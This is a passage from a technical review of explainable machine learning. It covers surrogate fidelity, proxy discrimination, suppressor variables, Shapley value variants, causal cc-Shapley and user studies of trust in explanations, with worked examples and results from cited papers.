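One remedy is to break up the usual combinations of features before measuring fidelity. In the first theorem's example, if an evaluator draws x₁ and x₂ independently, their signs differ half the time and fidelity falls from 100% to 50%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts fidelity on a finite set of points with exact equivalence, where the surrogate's output equals the model's for every possible input. An exactly equivalent surrogate can't omit a feature the model uses, because if changing race alone, for example, changes the model's output anywhere, the surrogate's output has to change there too. But how hard it is to enforce equivalence depends heavily on the types of model involved, and evaluators often compare outputs only in a limited region or on a sample.

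Altering inputs also raises the earlier problem of cases that never occur. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) examined models that decided by race or sex for real people but behaved differently on artificial inputs. Two scores based on altered inputs failed to identify the correct explanation in half of the tests. AXE, their score that uses only real cases, succeeded in all ten of its tests. However, the false explanations named features that predicted the output much less well than race or sex did, and they scored between 0.68 and 0.77 on AXE, compared with at least 0.95 for the correct explanation. A feature that closely tracks the prohibited one would score almost as high, as income band does compared with postcode.

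Evaluators can also compare fidelity on real cases between groups of people, since a surrogate that hides a feature may fit one group worse than another. This check can fail, as it does for the loan scorer. Suppose that the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.5 and that debts are spread evenly. The surrogate that replaces postcode with income band then matches 96.7% of decisions, both overall and within each type of district, so comparing fidelity by postcode reveals no gap. The evaluator has to look at the direction of the errors. In the districts with a postcode value of 1, every mismatch is an applicant whom the model refuses and the surrogate would accept. In the other districts, every mismatch is an applicant whom the model accepts and the surrogate would refuse. Large gaps between groups can be a warning sign, according to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in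 Counterfactual Explanations*, but any imperfect surrogate will have some.

### Asking the model about the prohibited feature

An auditor who can query the model can change a person's race in the input and see whether the prediction changes, so she doesn't need a surrogate to find out whether the model uses race. Unlike fidelity, this test also shows how many decisions depend on race. The third bail explanation matched 98.2% of predictions, possibly because other features served as proxies for race and gender, or because race and gender affected few predictions.

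Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six remaining law students a tool for exploring different explanations of the model, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. That share is close to the 9.1% among students who read the model's rules, but six people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Liu and Yang (2026) tested querying on a larger scale in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke and planted a flaw in 24 copies, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. The language model GPT-6 Astra then audited each copy three times. It could only submit made-up patients and read the predictions, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The surrogates it wrote for the flawed copies and eight unflawed models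 had an average R² of 0.976.

All three misses concerned the same logistic regression, in which the researchers had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had an average R² of at least 0.96 for every logistic regression, so nobody could have told from a fidelity score that the list of problems was incomplete. The auditor also raised many false or minor alarms. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed the test they had set in advance, mostly because the effects were real but small. The prompt had also named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple script written by people who knew the kinds of flaw found all 24. The study therefore shows that queries work well for an auditor who knows what to ask.

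An auditor can't query a model by changing a prohibited feature that isn't an input, such as an applicant's ethnicity when the model receives only her postcode. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) addresses this by dividing the features into protected ones, proxies that reveal membership of a protected group, and the rest. To test a decision about a man, for example, an auditor looks for a matching explanation for a woman, in which the protected feature and its proxies change together and the remaining features stay the same, and checks that it leads to the same decision. Changing only the protected feature could miss the discrimination, because the proxies would still identify him as a man. Someone must first decide which features are proxies, and people may disagree about a feature like income, which is related to both ethnicity and the ability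 to repay.

### Using a readable model from the start

Rudin argues for avoiding surrogates altogether. She argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model completely would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are. A surrogate can also match the model on every real case and still give the wrong reason, as the first theorem shows. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from the model. The bail study supports her on this point, since almost nobody who read the model's actual rules trusted it.

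Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate when the data has meaningful features. In her example, three rules that a learning algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida, are about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

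Recent results are mixed. In Liu and Yang's stroke data, the logistic regression was slightly better than the neural network at ranking patients by risk, with a score of 0.794 against 0.791 for death or dependency and 0.789 for death alone. But across Thackshanaramana's 24 data sets, logistic regression had an average accuracy of 79.2% and XGBoost 82.7%. A developer therefore has to try both on the data at hand. One of Rudin's proposals would require this by making anyone who introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Her stronger proposal would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that putting the burden of proof on the deployer would nearly eliminate black boxes from high-stakes decisions.

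Rudin acknowledges that companies profit from keeping models secret, and that a good readable model takes expertise and sometimes very heavy computation. A readable model can still use unacceptable features. The first of the three Florida rules uses a person's sex, a feature the law students wanted to prohibit. Unlike with a black box, anyone can see this and object.

Features that stand in for race or gender are harder to see, even in a readable model. Suppose a court replaced the bail model with the third explanation. The explanation's rules would then describe exactly how the court decides, without mentioning race or gender, and 98.2% of the decisions would stay the same.

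## Can an accurate account of the model mislead about the outcome?

When a court publishes its model's rules, the explanation cannot be unfaithful to the model. People can still draw false conclusions from the rules, because they often care more about the outcome than about the prediction. A doctor wants to know what is associated with a disease, and a manager wants to know why customers leave. A feature can have a large weight in an excellent model and still be unrelated to the disease or to customers' reasons for leaving.

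### A feature that only removes noise

Haufe and colleagues show this with two features. The outcome z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

x₁ = z + noise₁, x₂ = noise₂.

The noise in each feature averages zero, and the two noises are correlated. It is as if one microphone recorded a speaker and the hum of a fan, while a second microphone beside the fan recorded only the hum. Subtracting the second recording from the first makes the speech clearer, even though the second contains no speech. The second feature is a suppressor variable, like age in a model that uses it to correct blood pressure.

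Let the noise variances be 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation 0.8. When x₂ is higher by 1, the noise in x₁ is higher by 0.8 × √0.8 / √0.5 = 1.01 on average. The best model therefore subtracts 1.01 · x₂ from x₁ and predicts the class from the sign of the result. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, this model is

f = 0.70 · x₁ − 0.71 · x₂.

The larger weight goes to x₂, which is unrelated to the outcome and on its own predicts the class no better than a coin flip. A model with only x₁ is right in 87% of cases, and adding x₂ raises this to 97%. With other noise levels, the weight of the suppressor, x₂, can be more than twice that of x₁.

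The weights describe this model exactly, and a linear model with two features is about as easy to read as a model can be. Haufe and colleagues conclude that interpretable models have the same problem as explanations of black boxes. Publishing the formula doesn't help a reader who assumes that a large weight means a strong link to the outcome.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what popular methods report for this type of model. In a case with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, the positive x₁ suggests class 1, but x₂ shows that noise probably added about 1.01 to x₁, so the model predicts class −1. The table applies the methods' definitions to this case, except in the last three rows, which are averages over all cases.

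| Method | What it computes | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the output | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, unknown feature drawn from the whole population | contribution to the output | 0.35 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, unknown feature inferred from the known one | contribution to the output | 0.01 | −0.37 |
| Permutation importance | rise in squared error when the feature's values are shuffled | 1.91 | 0.51 |
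| Pixel flipping | rise in squared error when the feature's weight is set to 0 | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Pattern | covariance between the feature and the output | 0.91 | 0 |

LIME also credits x₂, because its coefficients follow the model's slopes. A counterfactual explanation, which looks for the smallest change to the input that reverses the decision, would raise x₁ by 0.25 and lower x₂ by 0.26. This would change the model's prediction, but lowering x₂ would not change the outcome itself.

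### The statistical association property

A method with the statistical association property, described earlier, would not credit x₂, because it marks a feature as important only if the feature is related to the outcome. It may still leave out a related feature without breaking the rule. Haufe and colleagues list the methods that mathematical analysis has shown to violate it:

- gradients, integrated gradients and LIME;
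- Shapley values, including both versions of SHAP in the table;
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a neural network's output backwards and divides it among the units of each layer, and the related deep Taylor decomposition;
- counterfactual explanations;
- permutation importance and partial dependence plots;
- pixel flipping, a perturbation test that people also use as an explanation method.

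A feature's Shapley value can depend on which quantity the method divides among the features. Wilming and colleagues found that one version, which divides the model's R², can give the suppressor a value of exactly zero.

If an evaluator sets x₂ to 0, the model's accuracy falls from 97% to 87%. An explanation that lists x₂ therefore scores well on a perturbation test, as it should on a test of faithfulness. Improving the test would not necessarily show whether the explanation misleads about the outcome.

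Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested attribution methods on artificial images of 64 pixels. A signal related to the class appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such data sets and scored each method by how well its attributions separated the pixels related to the class from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even when the classifiers were almost always right, LIME and permutation importance scored only about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, and Pattern came close to 1. Permutation importance and LRP assigned more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which contained only the signal.

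These scores are weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method loses points for highlighting a pixel that the classifier uses. The researchers also designed the data to contain strong suppressors, and acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice.

Pattern has the opposite weakness. In the loan scorer, f = 0.6 × debt + 0.4 × postcode, suppose again that debts are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The covariance with the output is then 0.10 for postcode, 0.09 for income band and 0.05 for debt. Pattern would rank income band above debt, although the model doesn't use income band. The method satisfies the association property here, since income band is probably related to default, but its ranking would mislead an applicant about the bank's decision.

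The association property can also be too strict. If the outcome is 1 when two fair coins land differently and 0 otherwise, neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it. A method with the property must mark both coins as unimportant. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at features one at a time misses such combinations. This is a serious gap because researchers hope to use explanations to find diseases that depend on combinations of genes, and it is hard to call the property necessary for that purpose.

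### Attribution that follows visible edges

An image explainer may highlight an uninformative region for reasons unrelated to noise removal. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. The table gives the chance that a classifier ranks a random cat picture and a random dog picture in the correct order.

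| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The classifier in the top row clearly relied on the watermark to identify the class, and the one in the middle row did not. Five methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of LRP, gave the watermark a lot of credit in all three rows, although attributions that reflected this difference would have given it much more in the top row than in the middle one. Whether the test picture contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the credit that its area received, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that does not use the classifier at all.

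Some of the attribution to the watermark may be accurate. The classifier that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse on pictures that contained one, so it must have reacted to it. The middle classifier could have used the watermark's area as a suppressor, to clean up the picture. But neither effect explains why the attributions were so similar for classifiers that treated the watermark so differently. A highlighted area in an image can therefore be poor evidence about the model as well as the outcome.

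### Should the explanation name the suppressor?

The model does respond to x₂, which is the natural defence of the methods on the list. An explanation that left x₂ out would be false, and a developer who deleted the feature as useless would lose ten percentage points of accuracy. Haufe and colleagues concede that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and Wilming and colleagues accept in their benchmark paper that this may help with debugging. They object that people use the results for purposes that also require knowledge of the data.

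Saying that a model "uses" a feature can also be ambiguous. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, x₁ = y − x₂, where x₂ is unrelated to the outcome y. The best model is f = x₁ + x₂, which recovers y exactly. Editing x₂ in the input while holding x₁ fixed changes the output by the same amount. But when x₂ changes in the world, x₁ changes by the opposite amount and the output stays the same. The model's formula therefore includes x₂, even though its output is unrelated to x₂ in the world. An explanation can describe either fact accurately, and a reader who knows only one may guess wrongly about the other.

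This matters most for protected attributes. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in both sexes and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. Suppose the marker averages 50 in healthy women and 60 in healthy men, and the disease adds 20. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a substantial attribution. A regulator who sees this might order the developer to remove sex from the model, which would then have to use one cut-off for everyone, say 65. Healthy men would average only 5 points below the cut-off and healthy women 15, so more healthy men would get false alarms. Sick women would average only 5 points above it and sick men 15, so the model would miss more sick women.

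The clinician might also wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease, or she might know that it doesn't and reject a good model. Haufe and colleagues point out that a weight on a protected attribute in a hiring model doesn't show whether the model exploits the attribute or removes its influence from another feature, because the attribution looks the same in both cases.

A suppressor also looks the same as a spurious feature, but deleting it usually makes the model worse on new data, whereas deleting a spurious feature should improve it. However, a suppressor helps only as long as its relation to the noise holds. If the correlation between the two kinds of noise fell from 0.8 to 0 at another hospital, the model with weights 0.70 and −0.71 would be right in only 81% of cases, compared with 87% using x₁ alone. A developer who finds a suppressor therefore still has to check that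 its correlation with the noise is stable.

### True to the model or true to the data

The two ways of filling in unknown features for Shapley values amount to a choice between describing the model and describing the data. For a set S of known features, the two rules are

interventional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with the rest drawn regardless of x_S,

conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) among cases where X_S = x_S.

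Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

The simplest case is a model that copies one feature, f = x₁. The features x₁ and x₂ are standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1 for the person in question.

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
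| both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ in only one row. Under the conditional rule, the expected value of x₁ is 0.8 when we know that x₂ is 1. We average over the two orders in which the features can become known, so the conditional value of x₂ is ½ · 0.8 + ½ · 0 = 0.4, and that of x₁ is ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.2 = 0.6. The interventional values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In general, the conditional value of x₂ is half its correlation with x₁, so if the two were perfectly correlated, x₂ would get as much credit as the feature the model uses.

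Chen and colleagues call the interventional values "true to the model" and the conditional ones "true to the data". They illustrate the choice with two applications. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform, to predict default. They then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

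This result is close to guaranteed. In a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the score by exactly the feature's interventional Shapley value, so no other ranking could do better. Changing a feature that is only correlated with the ones in the model does not change the score. The experiment also measured only the model's prediction, and an applicant might lower her score this way without becoming any more likely to repay.

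The second application used gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by their average Shapley values. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. When the activity of several genes rises and falls together, the lasso tends to use one and drop the rest, so an exact account of the model leaves out genes that matter. Conditional values spread the credit across all the genes in the group.

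Sharing credit helps when a biologist wants a list of genes to test, but she can't use it to tell which gene in a group causes the response. Chen and colleagues achieved much the same with a different model, an elastic net, which is a regression that spreads weight over related features. Its interventional values recovered more of the genes than the lasso's did. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing to compute the conditional values took six hours. When the goal is to learn about the data, the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of explanation.

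The name "true to the data" is also too strong for conditional Shapley values. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, object that these values are still calculated from the model's outputs. If the model has missed a relation in the data, the values can miss it too. A model that gives everyone the same score would yield a conditional value of zero for every feature, however strongly the features affected the outcome.

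### A protected attribute the model never reads

Michiels and colleagues apply the model f = x₁ in two settings. In a court, x₁ is whether a convict has offended before and x₂ is race. In a hospital, x₁ is a high heart rate and x₂ is obesity. They argue that the convict needs the interventional attribution, which gives race no credit and shows that the model has no racial bias. They argue that the patient needs the conditional attribution, because losing weight could lower his heart rate and so his predicted risk.

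Chen and colleagues see more use for conditional values in cases like the court's. A model can depend implicitly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, and a conditional value of 0.4 for race would reveal this. The two papers disagree because "bias" can mean two things. The interventional value of zero shows that two convicts with the same record get the same score whatever their race, while the conditional value of 0.4 shows that average scores differ between racial groups. Neither value settles whether earlier offences are a fair basis for that difference. If x₁ were a postcode instead, the values would be the same, but many people would judge the model more harshly.

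The table compares the results for x₂ in this model and in the suppressor model, using the same inputs as before. The comparison makes it easier to see what we can learn from each number.

| | f = x₁, with x₂ related to x₁ | f = 0.70 · x₁ − 0.71 · x₂, with x₂ a suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model read x₂? | no | yes |
| Is the output related to x₂? | yes | no |
| Interventional Shapley value | 0 | −0.71 |
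| Conditional Shapley value | 0.4 | −0.37 |
| Covariance with the output | 0.8 | 0 |

An auditor can answer the question in the first row with the interventional value and the one in the second with the covariance. The conditional value is non-zero in both columns, so an auditor who sees only that number can't tell a model that never uses race from one that uses it to remove its influence. Comparing the groups' average scores is a simpler way to find out whether scores differ between groups. Chen and colleagues mention correlation analysis as an alternative.

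Michiels and colleagues propose splitting the conditional value into a direct effect and an indirect effect through related features. For f = x₁, the 0.6 for x₁ is all direct and the 0.4 for x₂ is all indirect. The convict can see that none of the credit for race is direct. In the loan scorer, the 0.09 for income band would appear as entirely indirect, which removes the confusion about where it came from. However, the direct effect is not the same as the interventional value, which is 1 for x₁.

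The patient still can't be sure that losing weight would lower his predicted risk, because the indirect effect of obesity comes from its correlation with heart rate. If some third factor caused both, losing weight would leave his heart rate and predicted risk unchanged. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be more intuitive than correlations, but they use correlations because people seldom know the causes.

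### Adding a causal diagram

Martin and Haufe show how badly a conditional explanation can go wrong without causal knowledge. A patient ignores the doctor's instructions and eats breakfast before a blood sugar test. The reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose that the reading is 133. After a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate, the patient almost certainly has diabetes (99.8%). After one with 100 grams, the chance is about 0.1%, because the breakfast accounts for the high reading.

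The breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes, yet its Shapley values suggest that a large breakfast protects against the disease. Statisticians call this *collider bias*. A collider is a variable with two causes, here the blood sugar reading. Once we know its value, evidence for one cause counts against the other. The same effect appeared in simulated data in which a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes. The index alone had a positive relation to the disease, but its Shapley values mostly showed a negative one, because their calculation also includes the index's relation to diabetes among patients with known blood sugar levels.

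Their remedy, *cc-Shapley* (causal context Shapley), keeps the feature under study as an observation but treats the known features around it as if someone had set them by hand:

contribution of xⱼ in context S = E[Y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The symbol do(S) means that we set the features in S by intervention, which cuts the links from their usual causes. If a laboratory could set the blood sugar reading to 133, we could no longer infer anything about breakfast or diabetes from it. Breakfast then gets zero credit in every context, and the reading keeps its credit, including the extra accuracy from knowing about breakfast. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature always gets zero credit if it has no path to the outcome, or only paths that a collider blocks. In the simulated diabetes data, body mass index regained its positive sign.

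The method needs a causal diagram, which is often what the researcher hoped to discover. It also assumes that no hidden factor affects several of the variables. The number of contexts grows quickly with the number of features, and the method doesn't suit images, where a pixel has no fixed meaning. Most importantly, these values describe the outcome rather than the model. A model that corrects for breakfast does use C, so a developer who needs to know which inputs the model requires would need a different method.

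### A close surrogate and real insurance costs

An explanation can mislead about the outcome as a whole, not only about single features. A surrogate, for example, may match the model's predictions closely and still miss what makes them accurate. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compared three predictors of medical insurance costs: a neural network, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs.

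| Predictor | R² against the network's predictions | R² against real costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | not reported | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The surrogate is a good account of the network by the usual standard, but it describes insurance costs less accurately than the simple model, which could have been fitted without the network. The network does better than the simple model because it captures curves and interactions, which a linear surrogate can't represent. The 8% of the network's variation that the surrogate misses can contain that entire advantage.

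The gap between the two linear models is surprisingly large, though. On a single sample, the best linear fit to the costs can never do worse than a linear surrogate. If both are least-squares fits, the gap between them equals the part of the network's error that a linear formula could predict. Here the gap is 0.11, and the network's total error is 0.13. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe. Some of the gap probably comes from fitting and testing on different cases or from other details of the procedure, so its size is less certain than its direction.

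As a check, Eshbaugh used an artificial curve, y = x · sin(x) plus noise. The network reached an R² of 0.98, while the surrogate and the direct linear fit both scored about −0.01. The surrogate's fidelity was also −0.01, so in this case a user could have seen the problem from the low fidelity score.

Fidelity gave no such warning in an experiment on California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of districts by income and also tested it on the poorest and richest tenths.

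| Districts | Fidelity (R²) | Network's typical error | Surrogate's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Poorest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Richest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Fidelity was about the same in the middle and richest districts, but the network was much more accurate than its surrogate in the middle districts and less accurate than the surrogate in the richest ones. Someone looking only at the fidelity score would not have noticed that the network was failing in the richest districts.

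### Explanations read as facts about the world

Researchers often make the inference these examples warn against. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, searched more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used one of them to explain a model. They judged that 42% of the 150 drew conclusions about the data from the explanations. One paper used SHAP values to infer which smartphone features customers prefer. Another used them to infer what satisfies hotel guests, and advised managers to plan services accordingly. A third recommended machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

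Most of these claims concern a feature's *marginal effect*, which is how much the outcome changes when the feature increases and the others stay the same. Ragodos and colleagues simulated data with known marginal effects. They made the task easy, with a linear relation between features and outcome, independent features and an accurate black box. They checked whether SHAP and LIME gave the right signs, order and top features. The explanations typically failed to match the true effects, even in sign, and the match worsened as the number of features grew.

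Accurate SHAP values can mislead mainly because readers misunderstand what they measure. In the loan scorer, an applicant with a debt of 0.3 has a SHAP value for debt of 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.12, which means that her debt lowers her score compared with the average applicant's. A reader who takes the minus sign to mean that more debt reduces the risk has the effect backwards, even though the value is exactly right. Dividing the value by her debt's distance from the average, −0.2, gives the true effect of 0.6.

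Ragodos and colleagues found that this division brought SHAP closer to the true effects. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models also helped, as did changing some of LIME's settings, but combining SHAP with LIME for the same model did not. None of the remedies removed the problem, and correlated features made it worse. They advise using explanations to suggest hypotheses about the data and testing them by other means.

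The count of papers is somewhat uncertain because it depends on how the researchers read each paper's wording, and a loose phrase such as "has a positive impact" may sometimes refer to the model. The simulations also test SHAP and LIME against a standard that neither was designed to meet. But a hotel manager applies the same standard when she changes her services because of a SHAP chart. If the model has used one feature to correct another, she may spend money on something that makes no difference to her guests, even if the chart describes the model perfectly.

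## Do high scores help people judge a model?

The business papers show that people can misread an accurate explanation, so an explanation with excellent scores may still fail to help its reader. Researchers can check this only by testing people, and they seldom do. Of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods, one in seven included a user study and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, according to a count cited by Rawal and colleagues.

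User studies measure at least three different things.

- *Trust* is whether people say that they believe the model or would use it.
- *Deserved trust* is whether they accept the model's predictions when it is right and reject them when it is wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) scores this with two rates: how often people agree with correct predictions, and how often they replace a wrong one with the right answer.
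- *Simulation* is whether people can tell what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) separates forward simulation, in which people predict the output for a given input, from counterfactual simulation, in which they predict how the model will behave after a change to an input they have already seen explained.

If a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, someone who accepts every prediction agrees with all 80 correct ones and catches none of the 20 errors. An explanation can lead people to accept predictions this way, and so raise their trust, without improving their decisions.

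The kind of simulation matters too. Someone who relied on Explanation B, which lists income band instead of postcode, would do well at forward simulation, because B matches 96.7% of the lender's decisions. But if the applicant with a debt of 0.8 had her postcode changed from 1 to 0 and nothing else changed, a reader of B would wrongly expect the lender to refuse her again, when it would accept her.

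### What moves people's trust

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested which properties of an explanation affect trust. They recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, who saw four images in each of three tasks. Each image came with an invented explanation, supposedly of a different model, and the researchers gave every model the same accuracy, 97%. The explanation highlighted either the region an expert would use or an irrelevant one. A number beside it, such as 0.95 or 0.05, gave the share of nearby cases in which the surrogate matched the model. Han and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it measures local fidelity. Participants then rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

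One task was to tell male from female monarch butterflies, and the researchers taught the difference only to the students. In the second task, they taught both groups to tell monarchs from a similar species. The last task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the doctors were the experts. The table shows how much the average rating rose when one property improved and the other stayed the same.

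| Task and group | Expert's region, fidelity high | Expert's region, fidelity low | High fidelity, expert's region | High fidelity, irrelevant region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sexes, laypeople (doctors) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |
| Butterfly sexes, experts (students) | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| X-rays, laypeople (students) | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| X-rays, experts (doctors) | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |

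*An asterisk marks a significant difference after correction for 36 tests.*

Agreement with their own knowledge affected the experts' trust in every comparison, including those in the task that both groups had learned. Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on fidelity, but the evidence for this is weak. Only one of the four differences was significant, and the two for students looking at X-rays were small. The largest effect of fidelity in the study, 0.82, was among doctors judging X-rays, and it narrowly missed significance.

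When the explanation had high fidelity, the doctors had good reason to mark down a model that looked at the wrong part of the lung. At a fidelity of 0.05, the highlighted region revealed almost nothing about the model, yet they still took off 1.11 points. Han and colleagues regard the laypeople's approach as correct, but high fidelity isn't in itself a reason to recommend a model, since a very accurate explanation may show that the model is very bad. The models were also imaginary, so the study couldn't test whether anyone's trust was deserved. In the bail study, too, trust depended mostly on which features were listed.

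Many researchers use stated trust to judge explanations. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) reviewed 90 studies, 60 of which measured trust mainly through surveys and questionnaires. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a study in which 65 graduate students rated attribution maps partly by how far they agreed with the statement "I trust the model's classification". Someone can agree with that statement even if the classification is wrong.

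Explanations can raise people's stated trust while their decisions get slightly worse. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people judged whether a computer had correctly aligned 2D medical images with 3D ones. They were right 55% of the time on their own, 71% with an AI system's advice, and 68% with advice and explanations. Participants gave higher ratings for trust and helpfulness when they had explanations. The three-point drop in accuracy is too small to show that explanations did harm, but the ratings did not reflect the drop.

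### Catching the model's mistakes

A better test is whether people spot errors. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants photographs with a neural network's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Half of the participants saw everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the other half saw dogs of 120 breeds. One group on each task received no further help. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from extremal perturbation (which searches for the pixels that best preserve the label's score), or three similar training photographs with the same label. A control group saw maps from a program that marks the most noticeable object without using the network.

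| Help besides label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, neither attribution method was significantly better than a map unrelated to the network. On dogs, people shown extremal perturbation maps or similar photographs did significantly worse than people shown neither. The absolute scores are also less impressive than they look, because a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. The network was wrong on two-thirds of the photographs, a third of which the researchers had subtly altered to fool it.

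Nguyen and colleagues then left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, an automatic rule based on the network's confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people with maps were right up to 88.8% of the time. But people with maps of noticeable objects also beat the automatic rule by at least six points. Most people can recognise the objects in ImageNet without help, so drawing their attention to the object may be enough to help them judge the network's answer. Few people know 120 dog breeds, and on the dog-breed task people with maps did worse than the automatic rule.

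The result didn't reverse among 11 machine-learning researchers, who had more expertise with the tools. The six with similar photographs averaged 76.7% on ImageNet and the five with Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, though these groups are tiny. A later review of user studies, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), reports that attribution maps helped less than confidence scores in most experiments that compared the two.

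Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether people could choose the better of two models. The 796 participants compared models that predicted Airbnb prices in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, which made it less accurate in New York. Each participant saw bar charts of important features from SHAP, from one of two simple regressions that served as their own explanations, or from a random number generator. The table also gives the actual difference in accuracy between the models.

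| Explanation | 19 features: right choices | 19 features: accuracy gap | 27 features: right choices | 27 features: accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | – | 60.2% | – |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 0.01 | 46.7% | 0.14 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 0.01 | 54.3% | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 0.20 | 69.5% | 0.36 |

SHAP seems to have helped with 27 features, but its two models also differed the most, so the choice may have been easier. With 19 features, the regressions could hardly have helped anyone, because the two models were almost equally accurate. SHAP's result with 19 features is harder to explain, because the gap between its two models was large and people still did about as well as chance. People shown random charts probably reached 60.2% by using each model's error on one listing, which was also on the screen, rather than the charts. Choosing the model with the smaller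 error would have been right in six of the ten comparisons.

Most people in the LIME study picked the better of two text classifiers, but the worse one relied on words that looked out of place. A model trained in Los Angeles uses bedrooms and reviews just as a New York model does, so a list of its features contains nothing obviously wrong.

### Predicting what the model will do

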